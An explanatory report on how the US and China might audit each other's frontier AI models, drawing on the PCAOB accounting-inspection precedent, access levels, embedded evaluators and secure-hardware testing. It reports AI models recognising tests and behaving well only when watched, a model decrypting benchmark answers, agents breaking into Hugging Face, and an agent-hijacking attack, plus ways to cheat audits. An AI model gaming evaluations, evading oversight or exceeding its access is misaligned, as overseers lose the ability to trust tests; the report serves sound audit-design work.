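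The episode matters for safety audits even though it lasted only 18 days. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. As written, the letter would have required British officials to get an American licence to repeat those tests, and a Chinese inspector would have had almost no chance of getting one. Any agreement on foreign audits would need a standing exemption from such letters, because otherwise one side could end the other's access within hours. Washington would probably want the same protection from Chinese export controls, which under the October draft would cover the source code and private checkpoints that an American auditor might ask to take home.

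### What trade law adds

Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members from treating foreign products worse than similar domestic ones, or from favouring one member's products over another's. How these rules apply to AI models is unsettled. Paid access to a model looks like a service, and members must treat foreign services as well as domestic ones only in the sectors they have listed. Model weights offered free on a website do not fit easily under the rules for either goods or services.

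If the rules do apply, requiring a safety certificate for every model would be fairly easy to defend, but requiring one only for Chinese models would be much harder, especially while American developers can decline to take part in government testing. Strict reciprocity would also penalize companies for their government's inaction. If Washington admitted Chinese models only after Beijing had passed an audit law, it would shut out even a Chinese company that had passed every American test.

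In a dispute over shrimp imports, the WTO rejected an American demand for identical rules but accepted one for equal results, a distinction that also arises in the AI debate. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as American law did, and in practice required them to adopt essentially the same programme, with the same device in the nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this was unjustifiable discrimination, partly because American officials had not considered whether other methods would work in other countries. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness", and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban in that form.

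The WTO agreement on technical standards for goods supports the same conclusion. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent if these achieve the same purpose. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they trust the foreign testers. Neither duty would require the United States to accept a Chinese audit that it had reason to doubt. At most, American officials would have to examine the audit and explain what was missing.

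National-security exceptions weaken these trade rules. A WTO member may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States says that no judge can review such a decision. WTO panels have disagreed with that position since 2019, and in 2022 one rejected the security defence of American steel tariffs. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling has no binding force. China could win a similar complaint about a ban on its models, but the United States could appeal again and keep the ban in place.

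Even a working arrangement for accepting foreign inspections can be suspended over a wider dispute. China's compulsory certification scheme for products such as electrical goods includes periodic factory inspections, and Chinese certification bodies delegated some of these to certifiers in the United States. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) reports that China suspended this practice on 5 August 2026. China was retaliating against American restrictions on Chinese-linked electronics and on imports from companies accused of using forced labour in Xinjiang, neither of which concerned the quality of the inspections.

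## How China came to admit American inspectors of company audits

Since 2022 Beijing has let American inspectors examine the work of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, after refusing for more than a decade. This is the closest precedent for holding Chinese companies to an American audit standard. Beijing agreed after the United States threatened to ban the shares of about 200 Chinese companies from American markets.

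The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A company that sells shares in New York, such as Alibaba, hires an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and the PCAOB checks whether that firm did the job properly. Its inspectors interview the firm's auditors and read their working papers, which record what the auditors examined and why they were satisfied. This lets the inspectors judge Alibaba's audit without entering Alibaba's offices.

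### The refusals

The PCAOB inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. According to the law firm Skadden (2021), foreign governments that obstruct it have relied on secrecy laws, personal data laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which allow an auditor to hand over its papers only through a local regulator.

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which supervises the country's stock markets, ruled that audit papers involving state secrets could not leave China and that foreign regulators could not inspect Chinese audit firms without its approval. The following year the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four international accounting firms, and the Chinese authorities refused (Clifford Chance, 2022). In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the affiliates with breaking American law by failing to produce documents, and later settled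 the case. The secrecy concern had some basis, since the auditor of a state oil company may hold details of its reserves or government contracts, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to withhold almost any file they chose.

The two countries then tried cooperating without a penalty for noncompliance. They signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon concluded that China was not allowing enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

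A revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, wrote the CSRC's gatekeeping role into statute. Article 177 bars foreign regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China, and bars anyone in China from sending securities business documents abroad without the CSRC's consent. It also lets the CSRC set up cooperation with foreign regulators, so Chinese officials could later admit the PCAOB without amending the article.

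### Luckin Coffee and the delisting clock

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain, listed on Nasdaq in May 2019. In January 2020 the American short seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report by investigators who had filmed Luckin's shops, counted the customers and concluded that the company was inflating its sales. On 2 April Luckin disclosed that its chief operating officer and other staff had apparently made up sales worth about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million). Its share price fell by about three-quarters in a day.

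Luckin's fraud was a rather weak argument for PCAOB inspections. The company's own auditor, the Chinese affiliate of Ernst & Young, found invented transactions while auditing the 2019 accounts, and a PCAOB inspection would have come later. But the fraud was very effective politically. Seven weeks after Luckin admitted it, the Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without a dissenting vote, and President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2020.

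Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting that country's audit firms "completely". The SEC then names every company that used one of those firms for its annual report. If it names a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in that company's shares in the United States. The count began with 2021, so the first bans would have come in early 2024. The penalty fell on listed companies such as Alibaba and Baidu rather than on the officials who had refused access, so the companies had a strong reason to want Beijing to allow the inspections.

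The PCAOB made its determination in December 2021. PCAOB (2021) reported that fifteen firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had recently signed audit reports for 191 companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. Chinese authorities had said that access required a cooperation agreement, but had then taken positions that kept such agreements from being completed or from working. Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog’s milestone ends uncertainty over Chinese firms’ stock market* reports that the SEC named 172 companies during 2022.

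China's position began to change soon after the SEC started naming companies in March 2022. In April the CSRC began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations and proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection. The two governments signed an agreement in August, 20 months after the Act became law. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Act had "likely prompted" Beijing to settle. The sequence supports this, because years of negotiation without a deadline had failed.

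### The protocol of August 2022

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a "Statement of Protocol" on 26 August 2022. They did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently. The table shows both descriptions, as compared by the Congressional Research Service, and what happened that autumn, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December.

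| Point | American description | Chinese description | Autumn 2022, according to the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone | Both sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" | It chose two firms and eight audits without Chinese input |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone involved in the audits | Chinese regulators take part | The CSRC arranged for witnesses to appear, and the PCAOB completed all its scheduled testimony |
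| Reading documents | Everything without redactions, with "view only" procedures for sensitive information | Regulators must agree on how to protect sensitive data | Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing |
| Keeping documents | The PCAOB can transfer information freely | Chinese data laws apply, and Chinese authorities hand over the material | It received everything it asked to keep, in two batches |

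The CSRC therefore remained the gatekeeper but granted access when asked. This let each government make the claim it needed. The PCAOB could tell Congress that it had complete access, and the CSRC could say that no foreign regulator had collected evidence in China on its own. The PCAOB is the only source for the last column, and it had some interest in declaring success. It also had a reason to be strict, because several members of Congress were pressing for full enforcement of the law.

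### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. Quartz reported that the team was over twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal. Thirty people working only on inspections for the whole period would have spent about 34 staff-weeks on each of the eight audits. The real figure was lower because some staff were taking testimony for investigations, but the exercise still took a lot of staff time.

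The PCAOB chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong, and told the firms and the Chinese authorities of its choice only after the protocol was signed. It first chose five audits of the kinds that Beijing had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. It then added two audits in which the firms had played a supporting role, and an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. Being able to change the sample is valuable because a firm that knows the full list in advance can tidy the files on it.

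On 12 August, two weeks before the protocol, five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had already announced that they would withdraw their shares from the New York Stock Exchange. The Congressional Research Service noted that the first batch of inspections included no company managed by the central government. The PCAOB got complete access to the audits it selected, but the threat of delisting may have pushed out some of the companies whose audits Beijing most wanted to protect.

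On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier determination, which reset the three-year countdown to delisting. SEC chair Gary Gensler said China had complied "at least in 2022", in a statement reproduced by the legal publisher CCH. Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown to two years, so a new refusal would lead to delisting sooner.

The PCAOB published its reports on the two firms in May 2023. Its chair, Erica Williams, announced that inspectors had found that auditors gathered too little evidence to support their opinions on companies' accounts or financial controls in all four audits reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. These findings concern the quality of the auditors' work and do not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong. KPMG Huazhen said it had taken steps to fix the problems, and PwC said it was working with the PCAOB to address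 them, as Rappler (2023) reported.

Seven out of eight is much higher than the roughly 40 per cent the PCAOB found across all the firms it inspected in 2022. But the sample was small and chosen partly for risk, so it doesn't show how good Chinese auditing was in general. Williams said the results were consistent with first inspections in other countries. The first outside audits of any AI developer, American or Chinese, would probably find many problems too.

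### From 2023 to 2026

The two firms audited 40 per cent, by market share, of the US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99 per cent by the end of 2023. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

The arrangement then survived the tariff fights of 2025, though the PCAOB itself was nearly abolished. In May the House voted to fold it into the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate. SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed Williams out that July, according to Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* shows that the board completed 28 enforcement cases over audits in 2025 before she left and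 five in the rest of the year. Those figures cover firms worldwide, and a change of leadership often slows cases down. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and replaced most of its members.

Atkins has since raised doubts about the Chinese arrangement, telling senators in February 2026 that the new board would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" working under American rules. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, described this as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. Neither gave details of a violation in these remarks. The PCAOB had no determination against China in effect in December 2025, and it does not appear to have made one since.

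The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China in October 2026. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Access to the mainland has improved since the first inspections. Those inspectors worked only from Hong Kong, so in December 2022 National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* identified mainland visits as important for the system's survival.

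In November, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reported that Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. This could make inspections in China less intrusive, but it would also produce less direct evidence of whether Chinese auditors had done the work they claimed. That month the PCAOB also created five enforcement units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). Despite its name, that unit is unlikely to examine the safety of AI models, because the PCAOB polices financial audits.

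### How well the precedent fits AI

The PCAOB could demand access to Chinese audits because it already had written standards for a proper audit. Auditors, for their part, checked companies against accounting rules that thousands of businesses followed. Since 2007 the SEC has let foreign companies report under international accounting standards instead of American ones, but it would not accept a Chinese inspection of an audit firm in place of an American one.

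AI has no comparable standard, since the American state laws leave each developer to write its own. An inspector could check whether an auditor had held a company to its own promises, but could not yet say how much testing for biological or cyber risks is enough. China could reasonably ask the United States to settle that question at home before sending inspectors to apply the answer to Chinese developers.

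The penalty, a ban on trading in New York, would also work less well for AI audits. Among the leading Chinese developers, only Alibaba and Baidu appear to have shares on American exchanges, and both are also listed in Hong Kong. Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax are listed only in Hong Kong. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance appear to be privately held, so a ban would not affect the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Even Alibaba would lose less from a ban than it would have in 2022, because it made Hong Kong a second primary listing in August 2024 and mainland investors have since been able to buy its shares there.

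Washington has other threats, such as withholding chips or barring American cloud companies from hosting uncertified models. But a company can respond to such a threat by leaving, as PetroChina did when it left the New York exchange. Americans could no longer buy PetroChina's shares there, but they would still be able to use the weights Moonshot had already published if it abandoned the American market.

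The PCAOB also knew whom to inspect. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States, and the company names its auditor in its annual report. Fifteen firms audited 191 companies, so inspecting a few firms covered most of the market. No equivalent register covers frontier AI developers in both countries, and one would be hard to build from either China's filings or the American compute thresholds.

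AI also has no equivalent of these accounting firms. KPMG Huazhen and PwC in Hong Kong belonged to international networks, worked to American standards for their American-listed clients, and kept records that an outside inspector could follow. If similar firms audited AI developers, American inspectors could check a Chinese auditor's records without entering the developer's premises, which Beijing might find much easier to accept. Neither country's binding rules require such audits yet. The PCAOB also has a steady income for this work, and will collect $306 million in 2026 from listed companies, brokers and dealers (SEC, 2026). The US centre that tests AI models collects no similar fee.

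Financial papers are relatively easy to protect. Regulators can let an inspector read a page containing personal details but not copy it, and the rest of the file still makes sense. The same "view only" procedure could work for an AI company's test reports, incident logs and minutes of release decisions. It would not work for testing a model, because an evaluator cannot run the model with half its weights or learn how it behaves by looking at a few of them.

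Audit inspectors also review finished work. The company's financial year is over, the auditor has signed, and inspectors can compare the papers with bank statements and invoices. They can take their time, and the 2023 reports appeared about eight months after fieldwork began. An AI developer could release several new models in that period. Inspectors on the PCAOB's timetable could still establish whether a company had run the tests it claimed, reported its incidents and followed its framework, but they could not decide whether a new model was safe to release.

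The financial arrangement also gave the United States access to Chinese files while requiring it to give up very little in practice, although the CSRC called the arrangement "mutual" and "reciprocal". American companies generally do not list in Shanghai or Shenzhen, so Chinese inspectors had little reason to visit audit firms in New York. A reciprocal arrangement for AI would require the United States to let Chinese officials examine the audits of OpenAI and Anthropic, a kind of concession it has never had to make under the PCAOB agreement.

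## What an auditor must see, and how a rival could be let in

The PCAOB's inspectors can judge an audit by reading an accounting firm's papers. An auditor of an AI developer also has to examine a model, and the developer controls how closely. Closer access lets the auditor establish more, but it also reveals more that the auditor could pass on to others. American companies already argue with American evaluators about access, and an evaluator who reported to Beijing would worry them far more.

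### From queries to company records

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a paying customer could. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this "black-box" access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the system itself. Queries are easy to repeat, and the auditor does not need to know how the model works, so the same test can be used on American and Chinese models. Black-box access also exposes less than any stronger form, because the developer reveals only the model's answers. However, a competitor who collects enough answers can train a model to imitate the original.

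Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, beyond being able to query a model, auditors need "white-box" access to its inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, data and internal test results. Queries can show that a model does something dangerous, but they are poor evidence that it never will, since nobody can try every question. They also reveal little about why the model behaved as it did.

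A developer can give an auditor more access without handing over the weights. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer usually shows customers only a summary. An auditor who reads the full text may find a plan to conceal something. The developer can also let the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor supplies. If a few hundred examples are enough to make the model break into a simulated bank, it probably had most of the skill already and its refusals were hiding it. But the full reasoning is excellent material for training a copy, and fine-tuning can leave the auditor with a version that refuses nothing.

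An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity for signs of deception, although researchers do not yet know how far to rely on such signs. The developer, however, risks having its whole product copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. The developer can reduce this risk by letting auditors work with the weights only on its own machines.

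Documents, logs and interviews with staff can show an auditor things that testing the model can't, such as whether the company ran the tests it claimed and who knew the results. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

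This kind of access has changed evaluators' conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. For the next report, Anthropic shared a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a view nobody could have reached by querying Claude.

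Company records also contain the secrets most useful to a competitor. In a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a "roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the public version, but a Chinese auditor would be one of the people Anthropic was trying to keep it from.

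How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditor has to take on trust, as well as on access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" based on this. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. The second level uses more non-public information and covers the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They say that the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That is a serious problem for the reciprocity demand, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating would want the fourth.

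### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

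In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

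Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An intermediate tier will give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are much further from employee-like access. It signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI describes access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires, in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first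 job Amodei gave his evaluators, and an Illinois auditor will have to do it from 2028.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standard yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

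Those limits could hide a problem, because an employee who knows about a skipped test may not be on the approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its findings, but readers still will not know what the employee said.

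The CAC, a Chinese regulator, inspects companies under legal authority, while embedded evaluators work under contract and can be told to leave. But the CAC's powers depend on a company offering a public service, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Embedded evaluators can follow a model that may never be released. Evaluators such as METR also publish their conclusions, but an American official would need Beijing's help to learn what a Chinese inspection found.

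In practice, Chinese officials may also go beyond the written rules. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has sent officials from the CAC and its main economic planning agency into laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. American evaluators have no such power over a release. Amodei (2026) would at least make embedded evaluators compulsory. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included them among five principles for American legislation.

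### What each side fears

A closed developer in either country fears the theft of its weights most, because a rival could then use the model without paying to train it. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less to lose from theft because they publish their weights, although they would still want to protect a model before its release.

Copying a model through queries is slower but has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek had used some of its prompts to get Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

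Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, which outsiders cannot check, and they do not show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Amodei has nevertheless asked for measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted, and the House committee's November report repeated the complaint in stronger terms.

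An audit would add little to this danger if the auditor saw only answers. A test with 10,000 questions would involve one-fifteenth as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and about 1/340 as many as it attributed to Moonshot. The company could cap the number of questions and have the answers destroyed afterwards. The cap would need to be stricter for an auditor who could read the full reasoning.

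An auditor's job also includes finding vulnerabilities. In 2025 the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and reported them to OpenAI. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, its testers could take over the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A Chinese or American tester who found such flaws in the other country's agent might be tempted to tell their own security services first.

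Even an honest auditor gathers intelligence by being on site. METR's heavily redacted assessment still revealed that Anthropic had three unreleased models, roughly when it finished training each one, and an estimate that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). A foreign inspector who spent a few weeks talking informally with staff would learn much more.

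Chinese companies also have reason to worry that an audit could lead to sanctions from the US Commerce Department. An American auditor who examined Moonshot's training data and computing logs might discover whether it had copied Claude or used smuggled chips. An innocent company might welcome the chance to clear its name but would still hesitate to let its accusers search its files. An agreement would therefore have to restrict what governments could do with audit findings. Washington might find that hard to accept, since it would mean ignoring evidence that its own laws had been broken.

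### Four ways to let a rival in

The two governments could send inspectors to each other's companies, appoint a neutral body, accept each other's domestic auditors or use hardware that keeps both the model and the test secret.

| Design | Trust required | Information leaked | Ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors on site | The host must believe that the inspectors are not spies | Anything they see, hear or remember | Coach staff, clean up files or present a substitute model |
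| Neutral third party | Both sides must trust its staff, security and funding | The same material, but to people who do not work for the rival | The same tricks; either side could also bribe or recruit its staff |
| Domestic auditors under mutual recognition | Each side must trust the other's auditors and the government that supervises them | Little beyond the final report | A government could order a favourable report |
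| Tests inside secure hardware | Both sides must trust the chip and the test program | Only the agreed results, unless someone breaks the protection | Load a substitute model, train it on the test or tamper with the machine |

A government would find evidence from its own inspectors the most convincing, because it would choose them and could question them afterwards. But an engineer who understood Anthropic's training code well enough to audit it could reproduce some of it from memory. The PCAOB's inspectors, by contrast, had no commercial use for KPMG's working papers.

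If a neutral body ran the audits, that engineer would not be working for a rival government. Singapore is a plausible host, since it has its own AI safety institute and good relations with both countries. The body would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for American or Chinese developers or may want to. It would also hold secrets from both sides in one place, making it an attractive target for hackers.

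Domestic auditors pose the smallest risk of leaks and would be the easiest to start with. But they would do little to reduce the original suspicion, since an American who doubts Chinese companies probably also doubts auditors licensed in Beijing, and a Chinese official could have the same doubts about Accenture.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

Secure hardware could allow a test without either side showing its secrets to the other. A processor with this feature sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would go roughly as follows:

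1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may report.
2. The processor produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, called an attestation.
3. Once both sides have checked the attestation, the developer sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The processor decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

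If the program reports only a pass or a fail on each of 100 tests, it can leak at most 100 bits, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte each amount to eight trillion bits. Those 100 bits could still be sensitive if a rival learned from one of them that the model could break into a particular kind of software.

Engineers have shown that the basic procedure works on a small scale. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic in which one side supplied a model and the other a set of test questions. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public collection of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 inside a protected environment. Neither project tested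 a closed frontier model on behalf of a hostile government. A long test of an AI agent that needs the internet would also be much harder to seal off than a list of questions.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 American academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations, including for Nvidia's protected mode. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the company being audited would have if the test ran in its own data centre. The two sides could guard the machine jointly, but then inspectors would once again have to travel to it.

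Chinese officials would also object that Nvidia is American. The CAC summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged "back doors" in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. An American evaluator would be equally unlikely to rely on a Huawei chip. Even a perfect chip would test only the model it received, so someone would still have to show that the company used that same model.

A combination of designs would probably work better than any single one. Domestic auditors could read the records and interview staff, while the foreign government supplied secret questions for a test run on jointly guarded hardware. The foreign government would not see the records directly, but the test would give it some evidence of its own, and it could ask for an explanation if the test results did not match the domestic auditors' report.

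### What joint testing has achieved

Mutual recognition also requires testers in different countries to get comparable results from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten founding members launched in November 2024, has practised this. The United States, Britain and Singapore led its first exercise, which tested Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on languages and on whether it invented facts absent from a text. A second exercise tested models in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyber risks and leaks of sensitive information.

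The institutes were mainly trying out methods, because changing the instructions or the number of attempts can change a model's score. That is useful preparation for mutual recognition, but the institutes were on friendly terms and had no reason to deceive each other. China was not a founding member, and no American and Chinese government bodies appear to have tested a model together. The two governments could start with open-weight models, which neither side would have to hand over. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory both tested gpt-oss and Kimi K3 with the same instructions, they would at least learn whether their measurements agreed.

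### Who could do the work

CAISSI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI. They note that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. The PCAOB's budget is about 24 times CAISSI's. CAISSI depends on voluntary agreements with American companies and has no general power to demand their records. It would need far more people to audit Chinese companies as well.

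China has no direct counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. In October 2026 Lee and Hedlin still found no specialised central body. The CAC, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the science ministry share supervision of AI, and some agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best testers work in research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models or logs.

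Beijing could solve that problem quickly by giving such an institute legal authority. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC define the safety requirements while technical bodies develop the tests. They also describe an early framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models into those safe to release in full, those that need a staged release or restricted access, and those the developer should hold back for review. An auditor could check a company's releases against these categories once someone had written tests for assigning models to them.

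Private auditors have more of the necessary skill but are few and not always independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body like the PCAOB to supervise them. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay auditors, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

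Auditors are short of time as well as money. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there were so many records that the three delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the three described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. A foreign team would have just as many records to read, and would need to translate many of them from Chinese or English.

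### When a model recognises the test

All of these audits are weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real situations, but recognises a test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The auditor will see misbehaviour in

0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent of tests.

In 500 tests, the auditor would expect two failures instead of ten, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. If the model recognised every test, even a million tests would reveal no failures. This could happen because the model learned during training to behave carefully in certain kinds of situation, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

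Evidence from 2026 suggests this is already a practical problem. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts published in February, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. That month Anthropic reported on Apollo Research's examination of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model frequently remarked that it was probably being tested. Because of this, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In March Anthropic described two cases in which the same model, while answering difficult web research questions, guessed that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one and decrypted the answers.

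Even without this problem, test results may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The tests most suited to secure hardware and to comparing companies in two countries are short and standardised, which makes them especially easy for a model to recognise.

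Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic, by reading the model's reasoning, or by altering its internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. They can also study how the model behaved in normal use. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. For models that the public uses, the best record of normal behaviour is customers' conversations, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. Neither government is likely to let the other's auditors read these conversations.

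## Checking that nothing has been left out

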